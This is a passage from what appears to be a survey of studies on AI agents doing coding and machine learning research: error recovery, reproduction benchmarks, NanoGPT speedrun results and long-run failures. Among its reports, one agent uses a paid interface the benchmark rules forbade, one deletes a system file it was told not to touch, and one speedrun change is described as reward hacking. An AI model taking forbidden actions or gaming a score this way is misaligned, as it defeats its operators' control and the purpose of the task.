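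Agents can recover from errors of this sort. In their study of command-line agents, Zhao and colleagues found that 71% of successful runs recovered from at least one error. Recovery is difficult when the agent misidentifies the cause. Agents tried to fix the wrong problem in 24% of failed runs, but these attempts accounted for 39% of the wasted work because the agents kept trying plausible fixes without reconsidering their diagnosis.

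Small repairs also work better than rewriting the program. On CORE-Bench, agents that found the cause of a fault and fixed it directly succeeded 95.2% of the time, compared with 67.8% for agents that abandoned the original program and wrote their own. Agents probably rewrite more often when the fault is hard, which would make rewriting look worse than it is. But the gap was about the same (96% to 68%) on the 26 tasks where agents tried both.

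Rewriting code can also replace a crash with an error much harder to see. In another CORE-Bench task, Claude Opus 4.5 could not install a package for R, a statistical programming language, so it wrote its own version of the analysis, which prepared the data differently from the original. The new program ran without crashing but gave the wrong value.

### Errors that produce no error message

A program with a silent error still finishes and returns a believable result. The output shows no sign of a fault, so the agent has to suspect one and devise a check.

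*LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, lists typical mistakes. An agent may join two tables on the wrong column, sort a ranking in the wrong direction or put a boundary in the wrong place when filtering data. In one case, an agent's program looks for each item's nearest neighbours in a dataset without excluding the item itself, so every item is its own nearest neighbour. If the program predicts an item's category by copying its nearest neighbour's, its accuracy will look perfect.

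As agents get better at preventing crashes, a larger share of their errors is silent. Alizadeh and colleagues tested Claude Code (with Opus 4.6) and Codex (with GPT-5.3-Codex) on 221 tasks from 54 social science papers.

| Outcome | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 93.4% | 62.1% |
| Wrong answer | 6.6% | 20.1% |
| No answer | 0% | 17.8% |

Claude Code got past every missing package and broken file path, so its remaining failures were all wrong answers. Such faults often stopped Codex, although the same model solved 38 of the 39 CORE-Bench tasks. The contrast suggests that an agent's ability to repair an environment depends heavily on the test setting.

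A program that runs is weak evidence of a correct result. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) tested programs that retrieve figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. In the worst of four test conditions, 64.8% of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer, usually because they had filtered the data incorrectly. In the best condition, 20.7% gave a wrong answer.

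Running the agent again may not expose the mistake either. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) compared repeated attempts at the same software repairs and found that a model's wrong repairs were nearly identical across runs. The agent had misread the problem the same way each time, so agreement between runs was weak evidence that a repair was correct.

An agent's own tests share this weakness, since an agent that has misunderstood the task will usually test for the wrong behaviour. *FeatureArc* (2026) had agents develop software over several stages and checked each stage with hidden tests. In 239 stages, the agent's tests covered every stated requirement and passed, but the hidden tests failed. Faulty logic or a misread specification accounted for 54.4% of these failures.

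In the same experiment, agents lost much more by missing errors than by failing to fix them. After a failed stage, they overlooked the error 94.9% of the time. They repaired 34 of the 50 errors they noticed, or 68%. Out of 100 failed stages, agents noticed about 5 errors and repaired 3 or 4. Fixing every error they noticed would raise the number of repairs to about 5, while noticing every error would raise it to 68 if the repair rate stayed the same. That rate would probably drop somewhat, because the errors that agents notice now may be the easier ones to fix.

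Unnoticed errors do more damage when later work depends on them. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave coding agents chains of 20 requests from the histories of real software projects. Agents could complete most of the requests individually but only about half of the chains. Once verified, agents' code was nearly as good to build on as human code, so the study attributes the drop to poor checking rather than a lack of coding ability.

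Silent errors are still faults in the code, so better debugging would remove them. But the part of debugging that agents do badly is deciding that a result needs checking, which is close to the skill of judging results.

### When the agent has to write the method itself

High scores on CORE-Bench show that agents can run code that already exists. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when some of it is missing, by having agents reproduce one result from each of 100 NeurIPS 2025 papers. Where the code, data and trained model were public, the best agent succeeded on 41% of papers. The best rate was 27% where the agent had to train the model again, and 15% where no code was public.

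Even the 41% is far below the scores on CORE-Bench, but the two tests used different agents. Salunkhe and colleagues left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, and tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Muse Spark 1.2 and two others. Their computing cluster also rarely matched the hardware and software used in the papers, so agents had more to repair.

Most of the failures in *RECLAIM* were not crashes. Of the 400 runs, 68 never started an experiment, could not build the software or broke down before producing a number. In another 147, the agent ran the wrong experiment, measured the wrong released file or wrote its own version of the method without checking any part of it against the paper. Another 76 followed the method but did not match the published number. Nobody repeated these experiments by hand, so some of the 76 may reflect random variation or mistakes in the papers.

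Failed runs used on average only 29% of the computing power they had, so computing power was not the limit. Successful agents usually ran the paper's own program. When they had to rebuild part of a method, they checked their version against a figure in the paper before using much computing time on it. The two strongest agents made fewer unchecked rewrites than the two weakest, but they measured the wrong file just as often.

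Extending published research is also difficult. *RExBench* (Edwards, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to implement 12 extensions that experts had written for existing AI papers. The best of the 12 agents tested succeeded about 33% of the time, and with extra hints from people the best result was still below 44%. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) found that two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, still had room to improve at replicating papers, and that studies of language models were among the hardest to replicate.

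The strongest recent agents can nevertheless build large systems that work. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) examined how Claude Opus 5.5 matched or surpassed human-built systems for developing language models. The agent started its main pre-training run within 44 minutes, measured speeds before choosing the model's size, and based its training schedule on clock time so that training would finish before the deadline. It also checked that its code was correct as well as fast, which agents in many of the failed *RECLAIM* runs did not do.

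*ML-AutoResearch* (2026) found that only a small fraction of failures came from crashes the agent could not fix, on tasks where the agent has to find its own way to a better score. The strongest general models often failed because their programs ran but scored below the baseline they had to beat. The study attributes this to a lack of creativity in exploring solutions.

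## Do agents lack good ideas?

Agents rarely come up with new methods. But the best agents have made large gains on problems where an idea takes minutes to test, mostly by trying many variations on known ideas and keeping what works. The speedrun tasks with hints gave the agent the idea and left it to write the code. In a July 2026 study, METR had agents find their own ways to speed up a recent NanoGPT script, and estimated how much it costs for people to make the same progress.

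### What a 1% speed-up costs a person

METR interviewed two contributors to the speedrun who between them had set 25 of the 82 records up to April 2026. The contributors estimated that six of their records, which together brought a 9.8% improvement, took 142 hours, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record from its code and the discussion around it. The model's estimates for the six records were lower than the contributors', so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

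Most of that time went into ideas that failed. One contributor spent 25 hours on a record worth 0.7%, about 20 of them looking for a hypothesis. Another contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days at Christmas and found one that worked, which led to a record worth 3.1%. Both people ran most of their experiments on a single graphics processor, and one told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute."

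METR's estimate may well be too low. It excludes about 500 hours that one of the two spent over the year thinking and chatting about the speedrun. Spread over that person's 18 records, this comes to 28 hours each, more than the 24 hours the six records took on average. It also excludes the work of researchers whose papers inspired some of the records.

The cost per 1% stayed surprisingly stable as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. METR therefore treats human progress from here on as linear, with each further $2,500 buying another 1%.

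### Six agents with up to $10,000 each

METR ran six agents, each with a different model, starting from record 78 of March 2026 (85.56 seconds). Each agent had 32 H100 processors and could spend up to $10,000 on model fees and computing over five days. It could time its own work any number of times. METR then re-ran every version reported as progress at least 40 times, because a lucky run can look like an improvement.

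The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in this re-validation. The other four models made real progress. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, as much as one or two typical human contributions. At 16 hours per 1%, Opus 4.8's gain would take a person about three days of work.

The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person do equally well. A person with $3,300 would be expected to gain 1.3% (3,300 divided by 2,500), and Opus 4.8 had gained the same after spending that much, so its horizon is $3,300. GPT-5.5's is $2,300. Both figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost, so METR recalculated them for two other values.

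| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | GPT-5.5's horizon | Opus 4.8's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $160 | $120 |
| $2,500 | $2,300 | $3,300 |
| $10,000 | $9,400 | $14,400 |

If people can gain 1% for $1,000, they overtake both agents almost immediately, before the agents have found most of their improvements. If it costs them $10,000, the agents stay ahead for most or all of the budget that METR gave them. The $14,400 figure is more than either agent spent, so it depends on an assumption about how Opus 4.8 would have used more money. The speed-ups of 1% and 1.5% are more reliable because they don't depend on the human estimate.

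METR thinks its scaffold was inefficient. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, probably because the agents always had so many processors available. A more efficient scaffold would achieve the same gains for less money, but METR doubts that it would raise the maximum speed-up.

The choice of problem could bias the result either way. Record 78 already included improvements made by AI systems, such as record 72, so other agents may have already found some of the gains available to these ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed whether they train their models on NanoGPT, and such training would inflate the agents' results. METR had discarded an earlier set of runs that started from a much older record, record 12, because the models seemed to remember later records. In one of those runs, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one that people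 had added two records later. None of the models showed any knowledge of records after 78.

### Mostly tuning

METR then asked the speedrun's maintainer to review the ten main changes that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had made. The maintainer would have merged seven into the official script, but described only three of the seven as good optimisations and the other four as less general. The mergeable changes accounted for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's, or roughly 0.9% and 0.5% of the training time.

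The maintainer's favourite change came from GPT-5.5, which measured how long each training step took and then rewrote the code that feeds text to the model, for a gain of about 0.4%. Opus 4.8's best improvement gave the last stage of training a larger share of the steps. One rejected change stopped updating part of the model once the model's error came within about 0.001 of the target. METR considers this a form of reward hacking (raising a score by a route that defeats the purpose of the task), although the maintainer thought the underlying technique reasonable.

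The agents spent much of their remaining effort adjusting settings. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the script, most of which were different combinations of the same few numbers. The maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and said they were less useful for other models than human contributions, which more often change the model's architecture or the system that trains it.

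But people have made most of their progress with modest ideas too. In an April note, METR (2026) sorted the first 77 records by how deep the idea was. Together, those records cut training time by a factor of 31. Shallow and moderate ideas accounted for a factor of about 21, and deep ideas for the remaining factor of about 1.5. The most important deep idea was Muon, an optimiser (the rule that updates a model's weights during training) that developers have since used to train much larger models.

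Four of the 77 records credited an AI system alongside a person, and none of the four rested on a deep idea. METR found that the four looked much like recent human records picked at random, so they aren't evidence that agents have fewer deep ideas than people. One of the AI systems, Station, also found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months.

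Tuning may even be the sensible choice on a limited budget. By the language model's estimates, METR's human contributors spent about eight times as many hours per 1% improvement on original ideas as on ideas taken from existing work, so an agent with $10,000 to spend has little reason to start with original ones. But this explains less well why the agents kept adjusting settings later in a run, after they had used up the easy gains.

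### Why a second run does not double the gain

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, turn METR's comparison with apple picking into an equation, which shows how little a second run adds. The agent can reach only a share λ of the apples. After spending H on people and A on agents, the share of apples left is

λ·e^(−hH − aA) + (1 − λ)·e^(−hH)

where h and a are the rates at which people and agents find the apples within their reach. The first part counts the low apples, which both can pick. Agent spending does not appear in the second part because agents never reach the high ones.

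Suppose there are 100 apples and the agent can reach 20. For each $1,000, the agent picks 90% of the reachable apples still on the tree, while a person picks 5% of all the apples that remain (with money in thousands of dollars, a = 2.3 and h = 0.051). The first $1,000 spent on the agent gets 18 apples, and the second gets 1.8 because only two are left within reach. Someone with a large budget should spend about $1,040 on the agent and the rest on the person, because beyond that point the person picks more apples per dollar.

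In this model, an agent's result also depends on who did the earlier work. If people have already picked half the apples at every height, 50 remain, of which 10 are low. An agent run then picks 9, or 18% of what is left, the same proportion as on the full tree. If another agent has already picked from the full tree, 82 apples remain and the run picks 1.8 of them, or about 2%. The AI contributions before record 78 could therefore have shortened METR's horizons. A new AI model that could reach 40 of the original apples would pick about 20 more in its first run and then stall too, so progress by agents alone would come in jumps as new models appear.

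Cunningham and Shetty define a low apple as one that the agent can pick, so the model describes the plateau without identifying the weakness behind it. An agent may miss an improvement because it never thinks of it, or because it tests it badly and discards it. The model also fits the data only approximately. METR describes the agents' curves as L-shaped, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept improving by roughly the same amount with each doubling of their spending, into the thousands of dollars.

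### The same ideas with different results

Prime Intellect, a company that builds models and tools for automated research, has run agents on another track of the speedrun. On this track, entrants try to reach the target error in the fewest training steps, however long those steps take. They may change only the optimiser and related choices, such as the model's starting weights and the learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

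Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) describes two weeks of work by Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5. After about 10,000 training runs, Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. But the agents could read their human competitors' public proposals. Opus 4.7's best script relied on Contra-Muon, a method from one of those proposals, which it found only because staff had restarted the run. Staff intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress.

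Prime Intellect also tried requiring every idea to pass a novelty check, and under that rule neither agent improved on the baseline. This suggests that the agents' ideas were weak, but they may also have discarded some good ones. They did not always adjust basic settings such as the learning rate before testing a new optimiser, and a good optimiser can look useless with the wrong learning rate.

Prime Intellect made 153 runs with 18 models for *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026. Each run used eight H200 processors, and some lasted more than a week. The agents had no internet access. They started from a script that needed 3,290 steps. The human record was 2,600 steps, 690 fewer. The table shows the best run for some of the models.

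| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |

The human result isn't directly comparable with the agents' results. It was the latest claim in an open competition, still awaiting acceptance, and there is no record of how much time or money people spent on it. The agents also had to pass a stricter statistical test, under which the starting script needed 40 more steps than its official figure. The human result might also need more steps under that test, and if so, the table understates how close Fable 5 came. Newer models, however, may have been trained on descriptions of more of the winning methods.

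None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method, yet their results differed widely. According to Prime Intellect, the models nearly all found the same winning ideas and differed in how they ran and interpreted their experiments. Grok 4.5 twice gave up on row normalisation, a useful technique, because of bugs in its own code. Opus 5 returned to a setting it had tuned earlier, tried it with a newer version of the script and set a new record. When Fable 5 could no longer find single changes that helped, it tested pairs of changes that worsened results separately but improved them together.

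If these agents' scores had differed mainly because some agents lacked ideas, models with the same ideas should have scored similarly. Fable 5 also kept improving for longer than a simple reading of the apple-picking model would suggest. It reached 3,010 steps in the first 24 hours and made about half of its total gain after that.

Results from single runs are noisy. Two runs with the same model and scaffold were about 54 steps apart after 24 hours, so small differences in the table mean little. METR's comparison of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 has the same limitation because it uses only one run of each model. Other tests have been less favourable to agents. Prime Intellect cites Intology's NanoGPT-Bench, in which agents without internet access had about 2.7 days and recovered less than 10% of five months of human progress.

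Prime Intellect could not tell whether the lack of new methods reflects a limit of the models or the nature of the speedrun. Contestants have worked on this problem for a long time, and combining known techniques still improves the score, so an agent can do very well without inventing anything.

### Ideas from 28 researchers

A more direct comparison of ideas comes from AI safety. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train small language models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with whatever the user believes. Five agents worked on each behaviour in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw its score and tried again. The agents shared their results and a survey of published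 methods.

For comparison with the agents, the researchers recruited 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety, all of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten behaviours. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven behaviours and had up to eight hours for each. The researchers then carried out the ideas as written. On all seven behaviours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

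The people had only one attempt, though, and the scoring is harsh on first attempts. Each behaviour has three to five benchmarks. A method's result on each benchmark is the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that it closes, and its overall score is the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 50% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third therefore scores zero, even though its ordinary average is 33%. A method also scores zero if it clearly damages the model's general abilities. An agent that gets a zero can find the fault and run the method again half an hour later, but the people never saw a score. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea that passed the check on general abilities scored above zero.

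The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, so some of their lead comes from luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison between agents and people. Cost is a weaker explanation for the lead. Model fees were about $4 an hour for each agent, or at most $960 for five agents over 48 hours, excluding processors, while a single human idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200.

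For lying under pressure, the best human idea and the agents' best method were nearly the same. Both train the model on the honest answers it gives when asked plainly, so that it gives the same answers under pressure. The agents' version added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement was true or false, so that the model would learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything. That version closed 82% of the gap. The person had also thought of the central idea, so the agents' advantage here seems to have been the chance to refine it.

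The researchers also gave agents one of the human ideas to start from in each of 30 new runs, and compared these with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so the agents did not need a person to set their direction on these tasks. It is harder to say whether better ideas would have helped, because the human ideas may have been no better than the agents' own, and the agents were free to abandon them after a fair try.

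Both groups could also draw on the survey of published methods, which may have supplied most of the ideas they needed. When the researchers removed the survey from a run on sycophancy (agreeing with the user's false beliefs), the score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though with only one run per condition, this result is only suggestive. The agents stayed close to the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, and on power seeking, where a model takes covert or harmful actions to gain an advantage, 95% did. Runs that explored a wider range of ideas did not score higher.

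Agents could produce more unusual ideas when required to. Chen, Wen and Kirchner repeated two of the experiments but let the agent test only proposals that a language model found surprising. The winning method's novelty rating rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The human ideas had scored 36 and 41. The new methods did at least as well on the benchmarks. In separate audits, where another model tries to provoke the bad behaviour, the new method for power seeking did much better, but the one for sycophancy did worse.

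Language models supplied all these novelty ratings. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) points to evidence that language models focus less on novelty than expert reviewers do when reviewing papers. The ratings are therefore weak evidence that agents' ideas are as original as people's. But the result still conflicts with Prime Intellect's novelty run, in which agents could not make any of their unusual ideas work. The tasks differ in how much work people had already done on them. NanoGPT contestants had long been refining the same script, whereas the small safety models still had a lot of room to improve.

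In another experiment, an agent using Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's safety training. The agent could only write training data, not change the training method. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best model it produced scored 65% in the audits, compared with 72% for the released model. But the agent optimised only for the ten behaviours the audits measured, while Anthropic's training had to cover much more. The comparison therefore shows how far simple ideas can go towards a fixed target, not that the agent matched Anthropic's researchers.

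### When people carry out both kinds of idea

In the agent experiments, the same system has the ideas and tests them, so a poor result could come from a weak idea or from poor testing. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, separated the two by having people do all the testing. They randomly assigned research proposals to 43 experienced researchers, who did not know where their proposal came from. Nineteen received a proposal written by a human expert, and 24 received one written by a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model.

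All the proposals concerned new ways of prompting language models. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, and expert reviewers scored the finished work without knowing where the idea came from. Reviewers in an earlier study had scored the proposals before the researchers carried them out. All scores are out of 10.

| | Human proposal | Model proposal | Human idea, finished project | Model idea, finished project |
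|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

As proposals, the model's ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on every measure. After people carried out the ideas, the model's scores fell much more than the human scores, and this difference was also significant on every measure. The finished projects based on human ideas scored higher on average, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance.

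Differences in execution do not seem to explain the drop. Reviewers rated the two groups almost equally for code quality and for how faithfully the project followed the proposal. People with a model's idea spent less time on it, an average of 94 hours compared with 113 for the other group, but they said they knew their topic somewhat better.

Some of the model's proposals were impractical. Six called for human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, whom the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. But leaving out those six projects did not change the findings. Si and colleagues put more weight on what reviewers could see. Reviewers of a proposal often assumed the method would work, whereas reviewers of a finished project could see that it barely beat a simple alternative or that the experiments lacked an obvious comparison.

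The model's ideas were therefore weaker than they looked, though not clearly worse than those of experts. The model is two years old and had no chance to revise an idea after seeing results. The newer agents in the speedrun and safety experiments could do this, which makes the quality of any single idea matter much less. Testing 150 methods for half an hour each takes 75 hours of processor time, while a person would need more than seven years of full-time work to carry out 150 ideas at 100 hours each.

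Agents could do some of that work faster than people, but many questions in AI research need long and expensive training runs no matter who writes the code. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to have more trouble with pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, because testing whether a change works at full scale is expensive. Chen, Wen and Kirchner raise a similar concern about bad behaviour that appears only when a model works for days. They suggest training a model to predict which experiments will succeed, so that agents run only the most promising ones. People also find it hard to predict this. In the study by Si and colleagues, experts' scores for a proposal were in most cases only weakly related to the scores of the finished project.

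## Do agents lose track of the work on long runs?

Agents do lose track of the work on long runs, but they also struggle because they build on early mistakes without noticing them and manage their time and experiments badly. In a test on machine learning research, agents using GPT-5, a 2025 model, made little progress after about nine hours. Some newer agents keep improving for much longer, as Claude Fable 5 did on the NanoGPT speedrun.

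### Three problems with one name

Researchers use "lost coherence" for at least three different problems. The simplest is forgetting. When the scaffold replaces the history of a long run with a summary (context compaction), the summary may leave out a rule, and the agent loses that rule unless it also saved it in a file. This may be why GPT-5.1 Codex Max used the paid interface that PostTrainBench's rules forbade.

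Agents can also ignore an instruction they can still read. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was told not to modify sensitive system files. It later wrote and ran a script that deleted one, although the instruction was still in its context. A longer context window would not prevent this kind of forgetting.

In other cases, the agent remembers its earlier work, but the work is wrong. In another example from Wang and colleagues, an agent builds a database table early in a task without excluding deleted records. It uses the table in every later analysis, so all its totals are too high. The totals agree with one another because they come from the same table, so nothing prompts the agent to go back and check.

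An agent can also manage a project badly even if it remembers everything and its code is correct. It may start a long training run without a short trial, wait for a program that has crashed, or leave no time to evaluate the final model. A related problem is quitting early, as o1 did on PaperBench. Kirgis and colleagues saw agents drift from their instructions and leave budgets unspent.

### Five papers with the method removed

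In *ResearchGym*, Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested agents on machine learning research that takes many hours. From 1,387 papers at leading 2025 conferences, they chose five whose experiments could run on a single graphics processor. For each paper, they kept the data, the evaluation code and the baselines (older methods used for comparison), but removed the paper's own method. The agent had to invent a method and try to beat the strongest baseline.

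The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, which mostly test the same method on different datasets or in different settings. Each paper has one main sub-task. The agent could run the scoring program itself, so the tasks were verifiable. The researchers installed the software in advance so that setup problems would not determine the result.

The main experiment ran GPT-5 three times on each paper, with a limit of 12 hours and $10 in model fees per run. The table gives one measure from each paper's main sub-task, and higher is always better.

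| Task | Agent's average | Agent's best run | Best baseline | Removed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new classes without forgetting old ones (accuracy, %) | 30.8 | 80.4 | 86.8 | 88.0 |
| Processing text about materials science (micro-F1, %) | 14.1 | 42.3 | 83.5 | 84.9 |
| Finding the text that matches an image (recall, %) | 37.4 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Explaining predictions from time series (CPD) | 0.329 | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
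| Reinforcement learning (average return) | 580 | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

Only one of the 15 runs beat the strongest baseline, and on average the agent completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks. The averages are low partly because some runs never produced a score for the main sub-task. On the materials science paper, two of the three runs produced no such score and counted as zero, so that paper's average is a third of the best run's score.

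The successful run, on explaining time series, also beat the paper's own method on the measure in the table. But it scored below the baseline on the task's second measure, 0.525 against 0.573. Garikaparthi and colleagues report an 11.5% improvement over the baseline, which is the average of a 31% gain on the first measure and an 8% loss on the second. They attribute the success to a good initial idea, a task that suited gradual improvement, and careful work. The agent kept track of its results, made targeted changes and recovered from errors without repeating itself.

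### What happened after nine hours

Most gains came early, and scores typically levelled off after about nine hours. After that, the agent spent much of its effort on retries, debugging and experiments similar to those it had already run. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave the best run on each paper another 12 hours and $10, but the results did not improve. They think the agent was losing track of its work as the history grew.

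The agent may also have run out of ideas. The researchers examined more than 20 runs on the task of learning new classes, and every method added small trainable parts to the model and penalised changes to the parameters that mattered most for earlier classes. An agent that kept varying one approach would eventually stop improving, even with a perfect record of its work.

To separate ideas from execution, the researchers gave the agent a short description of the main idea behind each removed method. None of these runs matched the method's published score. On the reinforcement learning task, the agent described the idea correctly and wrote a program that was supposed to generate synthetic training data. The program never generated any, and the agent kept training even though the store for synthetic data was empty at every checkpoint. Its final score was 71, compared with 4,102 for the real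 method.

Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that poor execution limited the agent more than weak ideas did. In their experiments, though, the hints may have helped. Runs with a hint averaged 53% of the removed method's score and completed 56% of the sub-tasks. Runs without one averaged 39% and completed 27%. There was only one hinted run per paper, so the difference could be chance.

### Waiting for a program that had stopped

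Several of the clearest failures came from managing experiments. In one run, Claude Code with Opus 4.5 started a training job whose log stopped growing at 12:57. The agent checked the log at least six times between 20:46 and 22:13 and found the same timestamp and file size every time. It noted that the log was stuck but decided the program was probably buffering its output. Training had actually crashed. The agent saw the evidence at every check and explained it away, so it had not forgotten anything.

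Agents also made the opposite mistake. Garikaparthi and colleagues gave GPT-5 a tool for running several experiments at once, which should have let it test more ideas in the same time. On the reinforcement learning task, the agent started three jobs, saw empty logs and assumed they had failed. It cancelled all three after 52 minutes and scored zero. Across the five papers, runs with the tool averaged 13% of the removed methods' scores, a third of what the agent achieved without it.

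In another run, Claude Code found duplicate programs on the machine and tried to clean them up. One of its commands would have stopped every Python program on the system, including the agent itself.

After studying more than 35 runs, Garikaparthi and colleagues list seven recurring failures. Only one is mainly about memory. As a run grows longer, the agent starts to call tools wrongly and invent facts, and its summaries drop important details. Two others are about managing the work. Agents start expensive experiments before checking the code or leave no time for grading, and they keep no reliable record of which parallel experiments they have tried. Agents also commit to methods without basic checks, and change several things at once so that they can't tell what helped. The last two failures, endlessly adjusting settings and sticking with the first approach that runs, seem to come more from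 weak ideas. The list gives no frequencies, so we can't tell from it which failure does the most harm.

These problems persisted with commercial scaffolds. With up to 24 hours and $20 per paper, Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex averaged 62% of the removed methods' scores and completed 63% of the sub-tasks. Claude Code with Opus 4.5 averaged 24%, largely because it produced no valid result for the main sub-task on three of the five papers. Garikaparthi and colleagues found that Codex was better at debugging and managing its history but had similar main weaknesses.

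### How failures change as tasks get longer

The most detailed classifications of failures on long tasks come from studies outside machine learning research. Wang and colleagues took tasks involving websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms, and lengthened them by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. They then tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on the longer tasks.

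Success rates fell as the tasks grew longer, often abruptly. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini succeeded 93% of the time at the shortest length and 41%, 26% and 7% at the next three lengths. For the website and operating-system tasks, the researchers kept only tasks that GPT-5-mini had already solved. Its success rate on the short versions was therefore bound to look high, which explains part of the fall on those tasks.

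Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. They break failures down by type of task and by model, but not by length, so their breakdowns do not show this shift directly. The breakdowns do show how much memory problems vary between models.

| Main cause of failed runs | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 64.9% | 46.5% |
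| Information lost from the readable history | 18.3% | 2.2% |
| Unexpected or unnoticed changes in the environment | not given | 32.5% |
| Misunderstood instructions | not given | 16.5% |

Memory failures also varied by task. They made up 24.6% of GPT-5-mini's failures on operating system tasks, where it had to follow long chains of commands, and none of its failures on database tasks.

Mistakes that accumulated over a run made up only 0.1% of failures on the operating-system tasks and none elsewhere. Errors probably spread more often than this. When failures are labeled by their main cause, a bad plan that ruins 20 later steps counts only as a planning error.

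### Where the first mistake falls

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, traced errors from step to step in 2,518 runs on software repairs, command-line tasks and bioinformatics analyses. They had people mark the first mistake in each run. A decision counted as a mistake only if it was wrong given the evidence the agent had at the time.

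Agents typically went wrong earlier on command-line tasks than on software repairs. In the benchmark built from these runs, the median failed command-line run took 24 steps, and the median first mistake came at step 7. For software repairs, the medians were 23 steps and step 14. In about 43% of all failed runs, the annotators found no single decisive mistake because the run went wrong gradually.

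One wrong step often led to another. In software repairs, the chance that a step was wrong was 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In command-line tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this gap may come from difficult runs in which the agent would have made many separate mistakes. To check, Rahman and colleagues used a language model to classify each error as new or a consequence of an earlier one. New errors fell from 58% of the total in the first third of a run to 39% in the last third, so a larger share of the later errors resulted from earlier ones.

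Problems with memory and context made up only 1.2% of the 6,967 mistakes and stayed rare even late in a run. But the runs averaged about 30 steps and none went beyond 200, so many probably ended before the scaffold needed to summarise anything. Agents that work on a research problem for days may forget much more.

Whether agents recovered from a mistake depended mainly on the task. After a first mistake, they still solved 72% of the software repairs but only 19% of the command-line tasks. Yet they failed to notice 76% of their mistakes in software repair, while they usually noticed those on the command line. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference in recovery to the available feedback. A software project often has tests that expose an error and confirm that a repair works, even when the agent has not seen what went wrong.

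Within each type of task, agents recovered about as often whether or not they noticed the mistake. In software repairs, they recovered 76% of the time in both cases. In command-line tasks, they recovered 18% of the time when they noticed the mistake and 16% when they didn't. The same pattern of failure appeared in all four scaffolds, but the scaffolds ran different tasks, so some may still help more than others. Rahman and colleagues describe the recovery results as directional because they come from smaller samples.

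The bioinformatics analyses are the closest to research, and agents working on them were poor at both noticing mistakes and recovering from them, though this result comes from only 102 runs. Research projects often lack a ready-made test for each step, so an agent that makes a mistake may get as little help as those agents did.

### Does each extra hour become riskier?

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but this alone doesn't show that they lose track of the work. A longer task has more steps that can go wrong, so the success rate would fall even if the agent worked as well in the tenth hour as in the first. If agents lose track, the chance of failure per hour should rise as the task goes on.

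Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, worked out what happens if the chance of failure stays constant. The probability of completing a task of length *t* is then

S(t) = e^(−λt)

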